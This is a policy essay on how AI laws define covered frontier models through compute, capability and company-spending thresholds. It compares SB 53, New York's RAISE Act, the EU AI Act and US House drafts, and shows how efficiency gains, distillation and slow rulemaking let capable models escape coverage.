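A relative threshold covers a model if its training compute is at least some fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the fraction were one tenth and Grok 4's training run were still the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This keeps the number of newly covered models fairly steady, whereas a fixed threshold covers more new models each year as ordinary training runs grow past it. Epoch's projection uses the same one-tenth group as an input. In 2030, that group has 11 notable models in the median scenario, 3 in the conservative one and 56 in the aggressive one.

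But a relative threshold, like any test that compares a model with the best of its time, makes one company's legal status depend on what another company does. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, and a new model between those figures would escape coverage even though the change made it no safer. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which its owner may not publish. An agency could deal with the second problem by announcing a figure each year, based on confidential reports.

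### The same ability from less compute

Better architectures, training methods and data all reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given ability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic efficiency, although better data may account for much of it. If an ability takes $C_0$ FLOP today and the requirement halves every $h$ months, then after $t$ months it takes

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

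If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and three months after that it will take less than the EU's line as well. At the same rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when the American line was first set, takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, which is below both lines.

The eight-month figure comes from research on models released up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two other estimates, about six months and about seven and a half months. More recent work allows for much faster progress. Anson Ho, a researcher who writes for Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold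 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take in two years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 2.8 × 10²² |

At the highest rate, the compute needed for the ability would fall below even the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

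The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The older ones cover pretraining, while MIRI's also includes the later stages, where much of the recent progress has occurred. MIRI also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to match an ability that another model already has. Catch-up is the right measure for judging a threshold, because the law doesn't cover a model trained with less compute than the threshold, whether its developer invented a new method or borrowed one.

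The data are also poor. A common method is to pick a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the required compute falls. Often only a handful of models are available for each level, and Ho notes that the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. One of his more reliable examples is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. The comparison implies a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

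Abilities may become achievable below the compute threshold more slowly than average efficiency gains imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as compute increases. In its experiments, according to Ho, the transformer architecture was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, a developer with little compute gets less from each advance than a frontier developer. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

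Even at the slowest rate in the table, the training compute needed for a given ability falls from 10²⁶ operations to below 10²⁵ in less than three and a half years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Distillation and the clause that New York dropped

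A distilled model can be trained on the larger model's finished text alone or, if its developer has full access to the larger model, on the probability the larger model gave to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information. If the larger model gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the capital of Australia, the distilled model also learns that Sydney is the most plausible wrong answer.

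In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT, and training it took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. At the same ratio, distilling a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of the American threshold. The ratio for a modern general-purpose model could be quite different, but it would have to exceed about 25% to put the smaller model above the threshold.

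New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models distilled from frontier models. Under the State Senate's original text, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause could cover models trained with less than a twentieth of the compute in the main threshold.

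The act's distillation clause applied only if the larger model had itself crossed the main compute and cost thresholds, so it did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model. The New York State Senate also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which would have led to arguments over what counts as similar, like those chemists have over "substantially similar" drugs. And since the act bound only developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, a start-up could have distilled a competitor's model for $6 million without being covered.

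Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word, as Cooley notes. The amended text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but does not mention the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher.

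The amendment changes fairly little for a laboratory that distils its own frontier model. The original model still brings the company under the act, and the main loss is the public report it would have had to publish for the smaller model. The gap is more serious for a well-funded company that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and distils someone else's. The first version of the act could have covered that company, but the current one does not.

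Maldonado also mentions pruning, which deletes some of a model's parameters, and quantization, which stores them with fewer digits. These are easier to cover with a compute threshold than distillation. Unlike distillation, which can train a new model from scratch, both start with the large model's own parameters, so a court could treat the result as a modified version of a model that had already exceeded the threshold.

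### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training stages. New reinforcement learning methods then let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million on later stages.

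OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because the larger model would have needed more time and experiments, and it faced pressure from competitors. Epoch's list put GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though with low precision. If that is right, GPT-5 was also below the American threshold, even though it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a company threshold based on spending would have reflected growth even as the compute used in final training runs fell.

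Models can also improve after training. A reasoning model can work through a problem in many steps before answering, and software can have it try a task repeatedly and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing compute thresholds do not count this inference-time compute. It suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that can sample many answers or reason at length. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

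Adding inference to the total would not repair the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes a million tokens of reasoning performs about

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{6} = 2 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The model would have to do this 50 million times to reach 10²⁵ operations. A single dangerous answer uses far too little compute to affect the count, while the total across all users mostly measures how popular the model is. Regulators can deal with inference better by testing a model with as much time and as many attempts as a determined attacker could use.

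Some strong Chinese models fall far below the EU and American training-compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which is also below both thresholds and seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months.

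Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is uncertain which legal thresholds Moonshot's much newer Kimi K3.1 Pro passes. If Moonshot had increased its training compute fivefold a year, as frontier developers have on average, a model from late 2026 would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one. Passing the American threshold of 10²⁶ would have required about 33 times K2's compute.

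### The case for keeping the line

Defenders of compute thresholds can point out that leading developers still use very large amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and describes progress as "dominated by scale".

They can also treat GPT-5 as a temporary exception. Reinforcement learning could improve models with little added compute while it made up about 1% of training compute. Epoch cites one estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months, a pace at which it would match pretraining after eight months. Further improvement would then again require much more total compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

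It is still safe to assume that frontier developers need a great deal of compute, but no longer that the most capable model of the day was trained with more than any particular amount. In Anthropic's experience in 2026, some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch had noticed in 2025 that the models with the most compute were not always the best. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than its rivals without clearly outperforming them.

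Heim and Koessler would answer that the threshold is only a first filter, which may make mistakes. This is a good answer to the complaint that it catches too many models, because testing can release the weak ones. It does much less for the models that the filter misses, since nobody is required to test them. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Ansari would keep them to pick out models for closer attention, but not as a complete system.

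American state laws partly address the problem of capable models that fall below the compute threshold. One model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and some duties then apply to the whole company. A company whose best model used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore be covered because of an older or larger model, but not if it has never crossed the threshold. Developers can also spread one training run across several sites, which may make its total compute harder for outsiders to verify.

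Legislators or agencies can also move the threshold, but they have to decide which way. As Dean Ball described in Hyperdimensional in 2024, if the threshold rises with the frontier, only the largest companies stay covered, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. Leaving it fixed means it eventually covers much of the industry. The House bill of July 2026 would let an agency raise the threshold but not lower it.

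A relative threshold rises automatically, so it releases existing abilities faster than a fixed one. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. An ability that sits exactly on the line today would be below it by a factor of

$$5^2 \times 2^3 = 200$$

after two years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the law is for. If its purpose is to give governments early warning of new abilities, it only has to cover the developers who reach them first. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about 27 months at the eight-month halving rate, or in one year at Ho's best guess, and governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or prepare hospitals. If the purpose is to keep a dangerous ability under supervision permanently, neither a relative nor a fixed compute threshold will do it.

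### Data that would settle the dispute

To check a compute threshold, a regulator could each year take the 20 models that score best on a broad set of tests and count how many were trained with too little compute to be covered. The threshold would be working well as a filter if it missed only one, but if it missed eight, the regulator would need another way to find such models.

It could then estimate the catch-up rate for the abilities that worry legislators, which may differ from the rate for school-style exams. For example, it could record the compute used to develop the first model that can break into a defended company network without help, and each of the next ten. Developers would have to report the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, and state whether they had trained on another model's outputs. Otherwise nobody could tell a better training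 method from distillation, which works only after someone has built the larger model. Testing models at several levels of inference compute would show how much of their ability depends on the compute used to produce an answer.

The EU requires notification only from developers that expect to cross 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American state laws start at 10²⁶. Officials therefore receive the least information about capable models trained below these thresholds, which are the models that could show the thresholds are too high. A short report of compute and test scores from every developer that trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP would fill much of that gap, and would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

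## Who can update a definition, and how fast

Better data might show that a compute threshold is in the wrong place, but somebody then needs the power to move it. Hardly anyone defends a permanent number. Even *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by the AI developer Cohere that criticises compute thresholds, suggests making them dynamic. People disagree over whether the legislature or an agency should change the threshold, or whether it should change automatically under a formula the legislature wrote in advance.

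A legislature has the best claim to decide whom a law binds, since voters can remove its members. Companies also have fewer grounds for challenging a statute in court than a regulation. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that passing a statute takes more effort than issuing a regulation, gives opponents more chances to block the change, and draws on less technical expertise. An agency can revise its definitions more often if a statute clearly gives it the power, and that clarity matters more since *Loper Bright*. A formula can update a definition without anyone acting, but it can account only for changes that its drafters foresaw.

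Companies can lobby legislators before every vote on a definition, and an agency whenever it reopens one. If the law uses a formula, they have to get the formula they want before the law passes or persuade the legislature to amend it later.

### How long a federal rule takes

A US agency that wants to change a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final version and wait at least another 30 to 60 days. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates from several agencies that the process takes from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration estimates its average at 3.5 years, and the Department of Transportation estimates 1.5 years.

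The table shows how far the compute needed for a given ability would fall while an agency worked on a rule, if it halved every eight months. That rate is the slowest of the three estimates from research on models released up to 2023.

| Time to finish the rule | Fall in the compute needed | What an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start takes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
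| 18 months (Transportation's average) | 4.8-fold | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 42 months (the FDA's average) | 38-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

At the FDA's pace, a new threshold would be badly out of date on the day it took effect, unless the agency had set it for the technology it expected by then. That pace is close to the worst case, because the FDA's average includes rules far more complicated than a change to one number. Van Arsdale and Frazier expect minor changes to a definition to go faster.

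Agencies can also skip some or all of these steps "for good cause", when following them would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The Agriculture Department used this exception for decades to set weekly limits on sales of certain crops, because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An agency could make a similar argument about AI models, though a court might answer that frontier models do not change from week to week. Congress can remove the doubt by writing a faster procedure into the statute, as it did for temporary drug scheduling. For example, it can let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

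Agencies can be slow to update a definition even when the procedure is fast. Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary rulemaking steps, but the Commerce Department still took a year to cover Nvidia's A800 chip and 17 months to require a licence for the H20.

### The supercomputer threshold

The US government had already faced this problem in the 1990s, when it decided which supercomputers needed an export licence by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated the figure from a machine's design instead of measuring how fast it ran real programs.

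From 1996, a company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a civilian buyer in China or Russia. In 1997 Congress also required sellers to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit, but only with a report to Congress and a 180-day wait after it. President Clinton announced an increase in July 1999 that could not take effect until January 2000, so the old limit still applied when Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded it, in August.

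The licence threshold for civilian buyers moved faster. The administration raised it to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000, 28,000 that August and 85,000 in January 2001. Together, the four increases multiplied the threshold by twelve in 18 months. Officials wanted to protect American computer makers, who were losing sales of ordinary commercial machines because of a rule meant for supercomputers. President Bush raised the threshold to 190,000 in 2002.

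By then, limits set in MTOPS were failing because a buyer could connect many cheap computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work. No limit could solve this, because one low enough to cover the computers in a cluster would also have covered office computers. *Legal Considerations* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best". The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

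The executive branch could therefore raise the number four times in 18 months, but it took years to abandon the unit, which Congress had written into the 1997 law. A compute threshold could fail in the same way if an agency may change only the number of FLOP. California's vetoed SB 1047 had this weakness. From 2027 a state agency could have set new compute figures, but it could not have added a capability test, and only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost test. President Biden's 2023 order was more flexible because it told the Commerce Department to define and regularly update "the set of technical conditions" that triggered reporting.

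### How California's attorney general lost the power

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that "adaptability is critical" in regulating such a young technology. An expert group he then convened advised policymakers to make sure they could update a metric's value and also replace the metric altogether.

The next bill, SB 53, at first followed that advice. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, describes a version that covered developers above 10²⁶ FLOP until 2027. After that, the attorney general would define "large developer" by regulation and could review the definition every year. The new definition could have used capabilities or money instead of compute. Without a new regulation, the original threshold would stay in force.

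The July version also gave the attorney general three criteria for a workable definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. If the attorney general found that poorly funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the office could not add them to the definition and had to propose a remedy to the legislature instead.

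By September the power had been removed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes made to "address opposition concerns", along with an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The final text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025), instead requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on any changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

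The department can recommend any kind of test, including a capability test, but only the legislature can adopt it. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation. That is faster than the average federal rule, but only if legislators act at once, and nothing requires them to act. Companies also get two chances to lobby, first when the department consults them and again when the legislature considers the bill.

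A reasonable argument for the change was that the attorney general enforces SB 53, so under the July version the same office would have decided whom the law covered and then sued them. Lawmakers could have answered that objection by giving a separate agency the power to make binding changes to the definition, instead of removing that power.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained in September that the bill focused on large developers although small ones can also build dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Their complaint is fair, but the July version would not have resolved it either, because it barred the attorney general from adding poorly funded developers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi (2026) still counts the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions facing California.

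### Europe's unused power

The European Commission can already update its definition, a power that California's attorney general lost. *Article 51* of the AI Act, the provision on systemic risk, requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

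The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this provision as a duty to update. But the European Commission decides when an update is necessary, and its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says only that the Commission "may update the threshold".

*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the French government had asked for the threshold to be updated by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin. By July, both France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral had an obvious interest in a higher threshold, since outside estimates put its Mistral Large 2 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the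 present threshold but far below one of 10²⁶.

Some safety experts also wanted fewer models covered. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act. The independent chairs who led its drafting had assumed that its systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its existing tools, such as updating the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring tests based on capability.

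The Commission planned to brief member states on its review that September at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate on the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* that the meeting had moved to 24 October. The same month, the Commission's research centre published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the threshold at regular intervals. An internal note from early 2026 listed the review among that year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

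In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Digital Omnibus then amended other parts of the Act, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ when the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August. The AI Board met again on 18 November, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no revision in its summary of the meeting.

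The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Companies were preparing for enforcement, and a new number would have disrupted their plans. Developers of weak models can already try to rebut the presumption. It was also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. A threshold that is too low mostly means extra paperwork for developers. The delay would be harder to defend if the threshold were too high, because developers of models below it would not have to notify anyone.

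Even so, procedure does not explain the delay, because a delegated act can take effect within months and almost two years have passed since France's request. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether an update is necessary, so the Commission can postpone the decision indefinitely. California set a yearly deadline but gave its department no power to act on its conclusion. A statute could combine a yearly deadline with the power to update the definition, and require the agency to publish its decision and reasons even if it changes nothing.

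### Definitions that update themselves

Congress sometimes avoids the problem by adopting a standard that someone else keeps current. The federal definition of a drug refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions, which a private body revises. Congress also required the consumer safety agency to incorporate revisions of an industry toy standard into its rules. Federal agencies cannot choose on their own to adopt future revisions automatically, because a regulation must specify which version of a standard it adopts.

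Congress could define covered AI systems by reference to a test that a standards body maintains. Experts would update the test, but companies often help write industry standards, so developers might gain influence over whether the law covers their systems, in meetings that few voters follow.

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to go through a federal review before making any chemical that is not on an official inventory. Once a new chemical goes into production, it joins the inventory, so the category of "new" chemicals shrinks without a change to the rule. A similar definition could cover AI models until regulators understood their abilities, but an agency would still have to decide when it understood a model well enough.

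A formula avoids that judgment but depends on an assumption about the future. Suppose a law lowers a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP each year to match improvements in efficiency. After three years, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and 10²³ FLOP if they assumed that it falls tenfold every year. Both rates are within the range that researchers consider plausible, so the law would need a way to correct the formula. A formula may work best as a default that applies only if the agency misses its deadline, because an agency that disliked the result would then have a reason to decide.

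### Can an agency loosen as easily as it tightens?

The main objection to a movable definition is that officials may exempt companies by changing it. The record gives this objection some support. Every change to the supercomputer threshold described above loosened the controls, and France and Germany want the EU's threshold raised. The House's FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. Covered companies know what they would gain from a higher threshold, while the people a dangerous model might harm cannot identify themselves in advance and seldom write to an agency. A president who could not persuade Congress to repeal an AI law might also appoint officials who would raise its threshold until the law covered nobody.

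But loosening a definition is sometimes justified. American computer makers were right that a desktop machine was no longer a supercomputer, and the experts who wanted to narrow the EU's coverage were not protecting a start-up. Fixed definitions are also open to lobbying. SB 53's revenue threshold rose fivefold between July and September 2025, before the bill became law, and New York's legislature removed the distillation clause from the RAISE Act within months of its signing.

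Even if no one can change a compute threshold, models with the same abilities can fall below it over time, because more efficient training lets developers build them with less compute.

Legislators can make it harder, though not impossible, to loosen a definition. They can state what the definition is for, as California did when it told its department that "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A court could then strike down a change that did not fit that purpose. They can also limit what an agency may change, for example by requiring that the law always cover the developers of the five most capable models.

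Another option is to make coverage easier to extend than to narrow. An agency could extend coverage immediately, for a year at most, while it completed the full process for making the change permanent, but could narrow coverage only after taking public comments. Some developers would then have duties for months that they should never have had. That is acceptable when the duty is to publish a safety report, but much less so when it is to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

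## How each definition sorts the same six AI models

Suppose six developers each finish a model in December 2026. All except the in-house model are available in both California and the EU.

- The flagship: a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells access to it.
- The distilled model: an unrelated company with $200 million in revenue and $150 million in AI spending used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it on the flagship's outputs. It is about as capable as the flagship.
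- The unlocked model: a company with 15 employees took an open-weight model that another developer had trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then used 10²² FLOP of fine-tuning to stop the model refusing dangerous requests.
- The in-house model: a large company trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only for its own AI research.
- The laboratory's model: a laboratory with $5 million in revenue and $3 billion in annual AI spending trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and offers it as a free chatbot.
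- The weather model: a forecasting company that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It predicts the weather and does nothing else.

All the models except the weather model can break into a defended company network without human help in half their attempts, so a law on catastrophic risk should cover those five and exclude the weather model.

The table compares three real texts with two hypothetical laws. One hypothetical law covers any model that passes the network test. The other uses the Carnegie clause, which covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The quotations come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the EU AI Act and the June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives. For the EU AI Act, the table shows whether the systemic-risk duties apply.

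| Model | SB 53 | EU AI Act | House draft (June) | Capability threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Yes: above 10²⁶ | Yes: "presumed" above 10²⁵ | Yes: above 10²⁶ and $50 million in revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled | No: below 10²⁶ | On paper: "high impact capabilities" | No: below 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| Unlocked | No: the company itself "has used" too little compute | No: it used less than a third of the original compute | No: too little "gross revenue" | Yes | No |
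| In-house | Yes: the developer "has trained" it | Disputed: "placing on the market" | Yes: the developer "has trained" it | Yes, if someone tests it | Yes |
| Laboratory's | Yes, with lighter duties | Yes: "presumed" above 10²⁵ | No: too little "gross revenue" | Yes | Yes |
| Weather | No: not "designed for generality of output" | No: too narrow | No: not "designed for generality of output" | No | Yes |

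### Why the definitions miss some models

Neither American text covers the distilled model, because its training compute is about 3% of their threshold. Its developer has never trained a larger model, so no company-wide duties apply either. Even if the flagship's owner had done the distilling, SB 53 would encourage but not require it to report safety incidents involving the smaller model.

Under EU law, the distilled model's capabilities alone put it in the systemic-risk class, because compute creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission, a developer has the full duties as soon as its model has those capabilities. But unless the Commission adopts further tests, a developer has to notify officials only if its model reaches the compute figures. The company could therefore be breaking the law without officials knowing that the model exists, and it could reply that the Commission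 has not specified how to measure the capabilities.

A distilled model from the flagship's owner might be easier to cover in Europe, because the Commission mentions distillation when explaining why it treats a developer's later work as part of the same model. But its rules for counting compute support the opposite conclusion.

The unlocked model is a frontier model under SB 53 because the original training run counts towards its compute total. But the company that unlocked it is not a frontier developer, because that status depends on the compute that a particular person used or intends to use. In Europe, the company would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to meet the one-third test, 4,000 times what it used. Even then, the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits its documentation duties to its own changes and new training data.

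The June House draft has no such wording about the compute a particular person used. Only its revenue floor clearly excludes the 15-person company, and a similar company with $60 million in revenue might have had to argue that fine-tuning a frontier model is not the same as training one. The July House bill came closer to California's wording. Its basic tier has no revenue floor, so it would cover the laboratory's model.

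The capability threshold sorts all six models correctly, but only if someone tests them, as the example assumes. An agency may never hear of the unlocked model, and nobody outside the company can access the in-house one. The threshold might also cover a furniture shop that fine-tunes the original open-weight model to answer questions about sofas, since the model can still break into networks. The shop has added no danger, so full duties would burden it needlessly.

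The company threshold covers the weather model needlessly because it counts spending regardless of what the money bought. A clause limited to spending on general-purpose AI would exclude the model.

### A model that never leaves its developer

SB 53 covers the in-house model because a developer becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it releases the model. A large developer must also report to the state on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

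The public learns much less, because a developer must publish a report only when it "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outside experts access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment. The House texts define "deploy" much the same way, and the July bill also requires reports to the government on internal use.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The laboratory's free chatbot meets this definition because free supply also counts. A model that no customer uses does not obviously meet it.

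*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the argument that the Act applies anyway. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts "into service", which includes supplying them for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into such a system. An in-house model needs access to code, computers and data to do much research, so it has to be part of a larger system. The recital exempts some models used for "purely internal processes", but not systemic-risk models, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

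This reading is open to several objections. The Act's operative text on models mentions only placing them on the market, and EU courts let a recital clarify an article but not override it. A developer that runs the model only in California could also deny that it has put anything into service in the EU. The Act also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, as well as models and systems specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research.

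Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly because the Act separates scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law draws a similar line between scientific research, which means controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product research, which includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, a contained experiment would be exempt, but an AI system that helps a company build its next commercial model would not. However, scientific research has a broader meaning in a recital to the EU's data protection law, where it includes privately funded work.

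The uncertainty matters because developers may use their best models internally for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If a developer releases a covered model, its duties under the European Act also cover the development period. If it never releases the model, the Act may not apply, even though using AI to build more capable AI is one of the internal uses that most worry safety researchers. Pistillo's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the question doesn't arise under a statute that mentions internal use, as California's does.

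### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

Each definition misclassifies different models, so drafters often combine them. The result depends heavily on whether they join the tests with "and" or "or". Suppose, using invented numbers, that two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly cover 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that covers models meeting either test would miss 4% of the dangerous models and wrongly cover 19% of the harmless ones. If the law covered only models meeting both tests, it would miss 36% of the dangerous models and wrongly cover 1% of the harmless ones.

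| Error | One test alone | Joined with "or" | Joined with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Harmless models covered | 10% | 19% | 1% |

A definition that joins two tests with "or" covers more models than one that joins them with "and", because a model is excluded only if it fails both. With "and", failing either test is enough, which makes gaming easier because a developer can choose whichever test is easier to fail, as Nvidia did by giving the A800 a slower link.

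SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, moved from "or" to "and". The May 2024 version covered a model if either of these was true:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. Its developer used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the final version, which replaced the performance test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. That version also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The unlocked model would have fallen far short of those thresholds.

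The May version would have covered more models over time because it compared every future model with 2024 performance. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model trained with 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would match one trained with 10²⁶ in mid-2024. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough. At that faster rate, the figure would fall to 10²³ by mid-2027, and a law meant for frontier models would cover fairly ordinary ones.

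The distilled model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls between the two estimates for December 2026, so its developer could not easily tell whether the law applied. The definition also depends on the performance expected from a given quantity of compute, but the distilled model owes much of its ability to the flagship. Its developer could argue that nobody would expect such performance from so small a training run. A definition based on what the model can actually do would have prevented that argument.

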